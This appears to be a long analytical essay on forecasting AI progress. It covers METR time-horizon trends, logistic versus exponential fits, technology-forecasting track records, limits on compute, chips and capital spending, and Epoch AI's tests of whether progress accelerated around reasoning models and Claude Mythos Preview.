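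### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The slope may also be right for the past and the curve wrong for the future. A logistic curve with ceiling K can be written in terms of the exponential curve E(t) that it resembles at the start:

L(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K)

A logistic curve that starts out nearly exponential is only 5% below the matching exponential curve when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half its ceiling. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, the slowdown is therefore hard to see until growth is about halfway to its limit.

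Suppose the time horizon starts at about 5 hours and follows a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months. With a ceiling of 100 hours, it reaches 29 hours after one year and levels off just below 100. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, it reaches 40 hours after one year and about 9,400 after five. With no ceiling, it reaches 40 hours after one year and 164,000 after five. A forecaster could not use METR's first-year measurements to distinguish 29 hours from 40, or to tell in any other way which of the three curves the time horizon was following.

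Fitting a logistic curve to the early data does not solve this. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so noise determines which ceiling fits best. Small differences in the data therefore produce very different ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not using logistic fits.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where it reaches half its ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. Models from around that date had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling was between three and four hours. Opus 4.5, which they left out, had already passed that ceiling with a horizon of 4.8 hours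 on METR's older tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published within two weeks of the paper, is about three times the ceiling.

Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. A ten-minute miss therefore counted the same for a two-minute horizon as for a two-hour one, and the few highest points determined the shape of the curve. The team acknowledges that this makes its comparison with METR's exponential unfair, and presents the fit as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

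They have a better argument for why an exponential trend could end. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it, each of which follows its own logistic curve. When one levels off, the other is still climbing, so the product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the second one slows too. Their fit puts the midpoint of the base-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and its projection falls below METR's exponential after about July 2026. METR's November results do not show that plateau, so the dates look wrong. Even so, if past growth came from a series of technologies that each ran out, extending the trend assumes that the next one will arrive in time, and the trend itself provides no evidence about whether it will.

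### How well trends have predicted other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records, so we can test this kind of forecast against known outcomes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer. Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database.

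They compared two ways of describing an exponential trend. In the usual one, the technology has a fixed line, and each year's departure from it is temporary. In a random walk with drift, the line moves. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and nₜ is that year's random shock. Each shock is permanent, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

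The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk affects how a forecaster responds to a surprising result. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, when the trend line, which doubles every seven months, was at 8.2 hours. A forecaster who assumes a fixed line still projects 16 hours for November, while one who assumes a random walk starts from the Mythos result and projects at least 32. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

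Their test put the forecaster back in each past year with only the previous six years of data. From there they projected the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared it with what happened, which gave 6,391 forecasts in all. For a random walk, theory predicts that the average squared error will grow like this:

average of (error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the data window, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost. The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, so no amount of past data can reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope and shrinks as the window gets longer.

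With five yearly changes in the window, the typical error five years ahead is 2.9 times the error one year ahead. With 33, it is about 2.4 times. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so the slope estimate becomes the main source of error once the forecast covers more years than the data.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to come in runs, with a good year more likely to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added one number to represent this and set it to match the observed errors. The adjusted errors for all 53 technologies and all periods fitted one bell-shaped distribution, so the stated ranges were about as wide as they should have been. The calibration is good but not entirely independent, because they chose the adjustment after seeing the errors. An average over the individual technologies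 suggested a much smaller adjustment, which their tests rejected.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Forecasts based on longer windows of past data did better, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that could be tested properly. For these technologies at least, the rate of improvement was steady enough that old data remained useful.

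One such forecast is for the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with yearly shocks of around 15%. Farmer and Lafond projected that the price would probably keep falling at that rate, from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. They gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Experts using other methods have not always done as well. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

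Cost can also be plotted against the total number of units that manufacturers have made, a relationship known as Wright's law, instead of against time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so whatever causes the large errors affects both.

### Why AI series may do worse

The technologies in this test were selected with hindsight, which we don't have for AI. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 because the full record showed no significant improvement, and a forecaster at the start of a series could not have known which to drop. All the series also end by 2013, as METR notes. METR uses the same database as a baseline from before AI had any influence on the pace of discovery.

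AI's records are also short. The time-horizon series covers about seven years, so ordinary shocks still matter most in a five-year projection from the whole series. A forecaster who believes that only the data since 2024 are relevant is in a worse position, because a five-year projection is more than twice as long as the period those data cover, and most of its error will come from the estimated slope.

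The units are also less stable. Farmer and Lafond worried that televisions had improved so much that the price of one set isn't comparable across decades, and they expected better units to improve their forecasts. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Nguyen and Fithian found that some stretches of the time-horizon scale are much easier to cross than others, so a steady rate of improvement could appear on the chart as a change of pace.

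Measurement noise makes the random-walk method harder to apply. A manufacturer's price for a solar panel is a fairly exact number, so a forecaster can start from the latest price even if it is surprising. But a surprising time horizon is partly due to real progress and partly due to which tasks METR happened to have. A forecaster should therefore move the starting point only part of the way towards the new result, and further if other measures agree with it.

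Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. In their data, the typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. The fastest technology in the set was DNA sequencing, with a rate of 0.84. AI is outside that range, since a seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 and a four-month one is 2.08. If the relationship held there anyway, a typical yearly shock would be a factor of 2.5 with seven-month doubling and 5 with four-month doubling. AI has already had one shock of about the smaller size. In the nine months after METR's paper, horizons grew sixfold, about 2.5 times as much as the seven-month trend implied.

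A projection of what models can do without reasoning in writing went wrong even faster. Researchers fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast was that the time horizon for such tasks would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Before the end of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which was already well above the forecast for 2028.

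For one year ahead, a forecaster can reasonably give a central estimate with a range of a factor of two or three in either direction. For five years ahead, it is more honest to give separate projections for different doubling times and ceilings, and to say what would have to be true for each. Farmer and Lafond deliberately left the causes of progress out of their method, and they expected that adding data on production or research spending would improve it. In AI, forecasters know a good deal about those causes, including how much computing power developers can afford to buy.

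## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

A capability trend can continue only while the inputs behind it keep growing. The main inputs are training compute, algorithmic efficiency, data, reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses when it runs. A forecaster can check some of them well in advance. Large data centres take about two years to build, for example, so most of those that will train models in 2028 are already under construction.

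### How the growth rates multiply

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of those training runs has risen about 3.5 times a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. Better algorithms then get more out of the same computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year. The three rates multiply:

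3.5 × 1.5 × 2.7 ≈ 14

The result is the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning the compute developers would have needed to get the same model with the old algorithms. Fourteenfold growth is 3.8 doublings a year, with 1.8 coming from higher spending, 1.4 from better algorithms and 0.6 from better chips. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still double twice a year, and a capability trend that follows those doublings would slow by about half.

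The efficiency figure is the least certain of the three, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a more direct method, looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The savings ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, and the study calls the method quite unreliable.

Gains in efficiency may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which language models now use, accounts for 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute. Such gains are much larger in big training runs than in small ones. If that holds for future improvements, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms, and progress would slow by more than half. Epoch AI adds that better data might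 account for most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress.

### Chips, power and construction

Frontier training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Training compute has outpaced supply partly because the leading developers are using a growing share of the world's chips and partly because their training runs are getting longer, but both trends have limits.

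In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip supply.

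Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

Electric power has kept up so far. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its internal forecast for 2027 is more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, similar to New York state. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

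Because construction takes so long, a forecaster can check the trend against the sites that companies have already announced. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record-holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site Epoch lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. The seven-month trend would require more than 5 million by then, so the known plans fall somewhat short. Developers could make up the difference by training one model across several sites.

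In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays when chips pass results to one another. It did not include money, which is now the most visibly strained input.

### Capital spending and negative free cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. In January, analysts expected only about $485 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

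Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. In June, Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle. Capital spending was growing by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. It did so as projected. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies' capital spending was $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion, the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011.

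The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with the third-quarter results collected by 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
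| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet went negative two quarters early and Meta four quarters early. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and a build-up of unsold chips, so it overstates the effect of data centres.

A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative, because it pays for a data centre at once but counts the cost against profit over several years. But when free cash flow is negative, any further growth in spending depends on savings, lenders and shareholders. Investors have been willing to provide money so far. The five companies raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares in the first months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*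 (2026). The rating agency S&P expects the largest companies' free cash flow to stay negative in 2027 and recover by 2029.

AI developers with much shorter track records can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% they accepted on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. The evidence supports this well for the next year or two, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

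Over a longer period, the required spending becomes implausible. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling compute each year requires total spending to rise about 2.7 times a year, even with better chips. You's starting point is roughly $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. Growth at that rate would take it to about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current economic output. You thinks this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. *Trends in AI* gives a more optimistic forecast, in which the growth in compute and power continues through 2030.

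### Text and training environments

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that if compute kept growing until the end of the decade, the largest models would need about 1,000 times as much of it as those of 2025. Finding enough data for them might be difficult, but Epoch AI judged that images, video and AI-written text could fill the gap. Leading developers rarely disclose how much data they use, so there is no current growth rate for data to compare with the one for compute.

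The best recent evidence on whether developers are running out of useful text is indirect. Pretraining would be one of the first places a shortage showed up, but OpenAI reports that its pretraining loss, measured on its own code, fell steeply in 2026. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and the company's newest models are below 0.8. OpenAI credits the recent fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The test covers only code, so it could miss a shortage of other kinds of text.

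Reinforcement learning needs training environments, each with a task, tools for attempting it and a program that checks the result. Developers find it much harder to write a reliable checker for a research plan or a business decision than for mathematics or code. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. A shortage of environments would therefore slow progress on some abilities long before others.

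### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

Some forecasters expected the fast progress after 2024 to end once spending on reinforcement learning caught up with spending on pretraining. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
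| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing to the cost of the whole project, while the third makes the project 5.5 times as expensive. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as the rest of training, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If that grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

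Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, added that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI replied that Ord relied mainly on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that newer training methods are more efficient.

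People who made the one-time argument generally expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, with the time horizon's doubling time returning to about seven months. The slowdown does not appear to have happened in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was above the seven-month line in April, although METR's tasks could not measure later models reliably. In November, *Trends in AI* still gave the ECI's growth as 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If the rate had fallen back to 6 points a year in January, the average since September 2024 would be closer to 11.

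The argument was more accurate about the past. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Zvi infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then began to improve quickly just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning should have been ending. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI used little test data.

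If the curve is right, one input took over from another, much as Ge and colleagues' model of successive technologies would suggest. That kept the trend going in 2026 but made progress depend more on large pretraining runs, and therefore on chips and capital. Progress could still slow in 2027 or later.

### Are longer tasks just more expensive?

Ord makes a separate argument about running costs. Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for computation every time it does a task. If models complete longer tasks mainly by using more computation as they run, each increase in time horizon permanently raises running costs. A model might then be able to do a month of work years before anyone could afford to use it that way. Ord looked at the cost of running successive models on METR's tasks as their horizons grew.

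Epoch AI accepts that these costs can matter in the short run but doubts that they persist. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out, so he could not see how cheap the same ability became later. Developers can train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one, and newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after.

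Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost with human wages instead. Frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The figure covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, a 50% success rate would double it to about 6%, not counting the cost of human checking. That is still far below the cost of a person doing the task, so running costs don't seem to have held back the use of AI on such tasks.

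Ord's concern applies better to the industry's total computing needs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. When chips are scarce, using them to serve customers leaves developers with fewer for training, although those customers also provide the revenue to buy more.

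### One, three and five years ahead

The inputs look secure for the next year. Companies have ordered the chips, construction is under way, and lenders have committed much of the money. Late deliveries could delay particular models by some months, but a forecaster has no good reason to lower a one-year projection because of the inputs.

The supply of training compute is less certain three years ahead, because by late 2029 the leading developers will probably have little room left to lengthen their training runs or take a larger share of the world's chips. If training compute then grows only as fast as chip sales have since 2024, effective compute will double about 2.8 times a year instead of 3.8. If growth in the time horizon slows in proportion, a doubling time of four months would become about five and a half months. The supply of text and training environments is harder to judge because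 nobody outside the developers can measure it.

Capital is the input least likely to keep growing throughout a five-year projection. If annual spending has levelled off by late 2031, better chips and algorithms alone would double effective compute about twice a year, and the same time horizon would double every seven and a half months. The pace could be slower still if algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs. It could be faster if AI revenue pays for another round of expansion or if AI finds better algorithms itself.

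## Testing whether progress has sped up

A curve that can bend always fits past results at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is one of the shapes it can take. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. In the table below, an imaginary index gains 2 points with every release, and random error moves some scores by a point or two. The last two columns show a straight line and a quadratic curve, both fitted to releases 0 to 4 and then extended.

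| Release | Score | Straight line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.2 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 101 | 101.6 | 101.2 |
| 2 | 104 | 104.0 | 103.1 |
| 3 | 105 | 106.4 | 106.0 |
| 4 | 110 | 108.8 | 109.7 |
| 5 (prediction) | 111 | 111.2 | 114.2 |
| 6 (prediction) | 112 | 113.6 | 119.6 |

On the five scores used in the fit, the curve's typical error is about a third smaller than the line's. On the next two scores, the curve misses by 3.2 and 7.6 points, while the line misses by 0.2 and 1.6. Release 4 scored high by luck, which made the fitted curve bend upward.

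Analysts guard against this with cross-validation. They fit each curve to part of the series, use it to predict the rest, and prefer the curve with the smallest prediction errors. The leave-one-out version predicts each point from all the others, which helps distinguish a series that stepped up once from one that is still climbing. The blog Entropic Thoughts applied it to METR's data on how often software maintainers would accept AI-written fixes. METR had drawn a gently rising line through the acceptance rates, while the blog described a possible step up in late 2024 and no sign of improvement since early 2025.

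Another safeguard is to penalise each curve for its complexity. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of parameters, which are the numbers the software adjusts to fit the curve. The curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. A line that changes slope once has two more parameters than a straight line, one for the date of the break and one for the new slope. With 15 data points, adding the break has to cut S by about 30% to lower the BIC, while with 60 points a cut of 13% is enough.

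Neither safeguard covers the choices an analyst makes before fitting a trend, such as which AI models to include. The analyst can address those by preparing the data in several reasonable ways and checking whether the conclusion holds each time.

### Epoch AI's four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI combined all three methods in its April 2026 study. Two of its four metrics were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It built the other two using item response theory. One is a mathematics index that combines question-by-question results from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. The other is based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI rescaled the WeirdML scores before building this index, because guessing earns some credit on parts of the benchmark and 100% is unattainable on some questions. If guessing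 earns 20% on a question and the ceiling is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%.

It then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | No acceleration |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
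| Piecewise line | One line, with at most one break | The slope may change once, if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Slope rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Slope rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

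The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve on that scale would mean the horizon itself grows much faster than exponentially.

Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the data up to that point, measured how well each predicted the later scores, added one observation, and repeated the process. It recorded errors for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance that the six-month errors would count most, which prevented it from later picking whichever period favoured the answer it expected.

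It also prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a new record on release. The second used the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave every day the best score available by then. The fourth also gave every day a score, but drew straight lines between records so that scores rose gradually instead of jumping at each new record. The daily versions matter because developers have been releasing models more often. If every release counts equally, years with more releases have more influence on the result, and a faster release schedule can look like faster progress.

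Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the ranking changed when some data was removed. It dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The broad conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. This is weak evidence of steady progress, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a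 break hard to detect.

The reasoning split has an advantage over a break that software places wherever it fits best, because a model's design, not its score, determines which line it belongs to. But Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it chose to try this split, and no penalty for extra parameters corrects for that.

The date of the break is also less certain than the name suggests. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is some months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. This may be because reinforcement learning was already improving models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write out long reasoning. Epoch AI says its label covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning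 and more computation when a model answers.

### Whether the three metrics could share an error

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

A more fundamental objection is that the three metrics may agree because they share a flaw. The ECI and the mathematics index both use Epoch AI's benchmark results, and all three metrics use the same kind of S-shaped curve to turn passes and failures into a scale. People also design benchmarks to be difficult but not impossible for current models, and developers then train models in the skills the benchmarks test. A change in how benchmarks and training influence each other could steepen all three lines without an equal change in general ability.

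Time horizon data give this objection some support. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The best models' horizons crossed that range between early 2023 and late 2024, so they would have risen quickly then even if the models' ability had improved at a constant rate. This could account for part of the 2024 break, but it can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes.

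Records from outside AI testing offer a separate check. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR found clear changes of slope in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results. It found no comparable change in seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish, file compression and the training of a small language model called nanoGPT. Progress in these fields is easy to check, and AI had already contributed to two of the seven, so being easy to check was not enough to produce an acceleration. One of the series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has changed a great deal since METR published the study in August. The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that an AI-generated method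 lowered it from about 2.37, which had taken decades to reach, to 2.25.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on how much progress sped up in 2024 than on whether it did. The three metrics overlap, so they deserve less weight than three independent ones would, and "two to three times faster" describes only test scores in two subjects.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

The newest results prompt debates about acceleration, but they are also the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was two months older, but METR's intervals for the two models overlap between 5.3 and 13.6 hours. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

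The ECI shows the same difficulty. By Epoch AI's scores, the record rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, or about 10 points a year. It then reached 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 19 points a year. But each score could be off by about 2 points either way. If the errors are independent, the later rate could be anywhere from 8 to 29 points a year, so progress may not have sped up.

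Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise. It was above the earlier trends in both METR's time horizon and AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which suggested that the trends had steepened. But there were good reasons to treat the model as an outlier. It cost customers about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the ECI, so part of the gain may have been catching up. The model's most striking results were in cybersecurity, where it could combine five software flaws into one attack. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* argues that this leap probably came from the way attacks combine several steps and did not require an off-trend rise in intelligence. A dramatic new ability is therefore poor evidence of how fast a general index is rising.

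The April data could not rule out a one-off jump, but later models have made one much less likely. According to Zvi, adding the internal models from METR's November assessment raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. METR's interval for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end means faster progress.

The internal models add less information about the trend than their number suggests, because two of them are probably not independent of the public models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that these two have the same dates as public models and are probably versions of the same base models. Their scores are within 1.7 points of their public counterparts' scores, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

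dprkay also refitted METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data well. METR's results count against a jump with no change of slope, but a jump combined with a smaller change remains possible. For a one-year forecast, the difference is small. The new slope in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which puts the old one at about 15. With a ratio of 1.63 it would be 25, and after a year the two forecasts would be only 4 points apart, or less than two months of progress at the faster rate.

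A forecaster also has to decide whose trend to test. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist split the ECI by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and the industry's slope doubled too because OpenAI's models then held most of the records. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. This change is visible in the public ECI, without including any internal models, and it began before Mythos.

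On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. It would therefore be wrong to multiply Epoch AI's figure for 2024 by METR's for 2026 and conclude that the frontier now moves about four times as fast as in 2023. The public data are too sparse to say exactly when each company's slope changed. Even so, the evidence by November supports a lasting acceleration at Anthropic better than an isolated success with Mythos. Whether AI's help with research caused the acceleration is a separate question.

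### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The metrics so far all measure finished models, so they combine gains from every stage of training. Pretraining loss measures only the base model. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of this loss for its models going back to GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested each model on a fixed snapshot of company code that was kept out of training.

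A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss is

L = −(average of ln p)

A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

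OpenAI's post gives figures in its text for only a few models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports several more, along with the models' AECI scores, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
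| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| Unnamed model | – | 0.76 | 2.14 | – |

OpenAI does not name the model with a loss of about 0.76, saying only that it produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, another set of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) writes that it was probably GPT-6.2 or an internal model built on the same base. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

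The table shows why loss can't replace the other metrics. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found therefore barely shows in OpenAI's losses, as expected if reasoning and reinforcement learning caused it.

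### METR's sevenfold estimate

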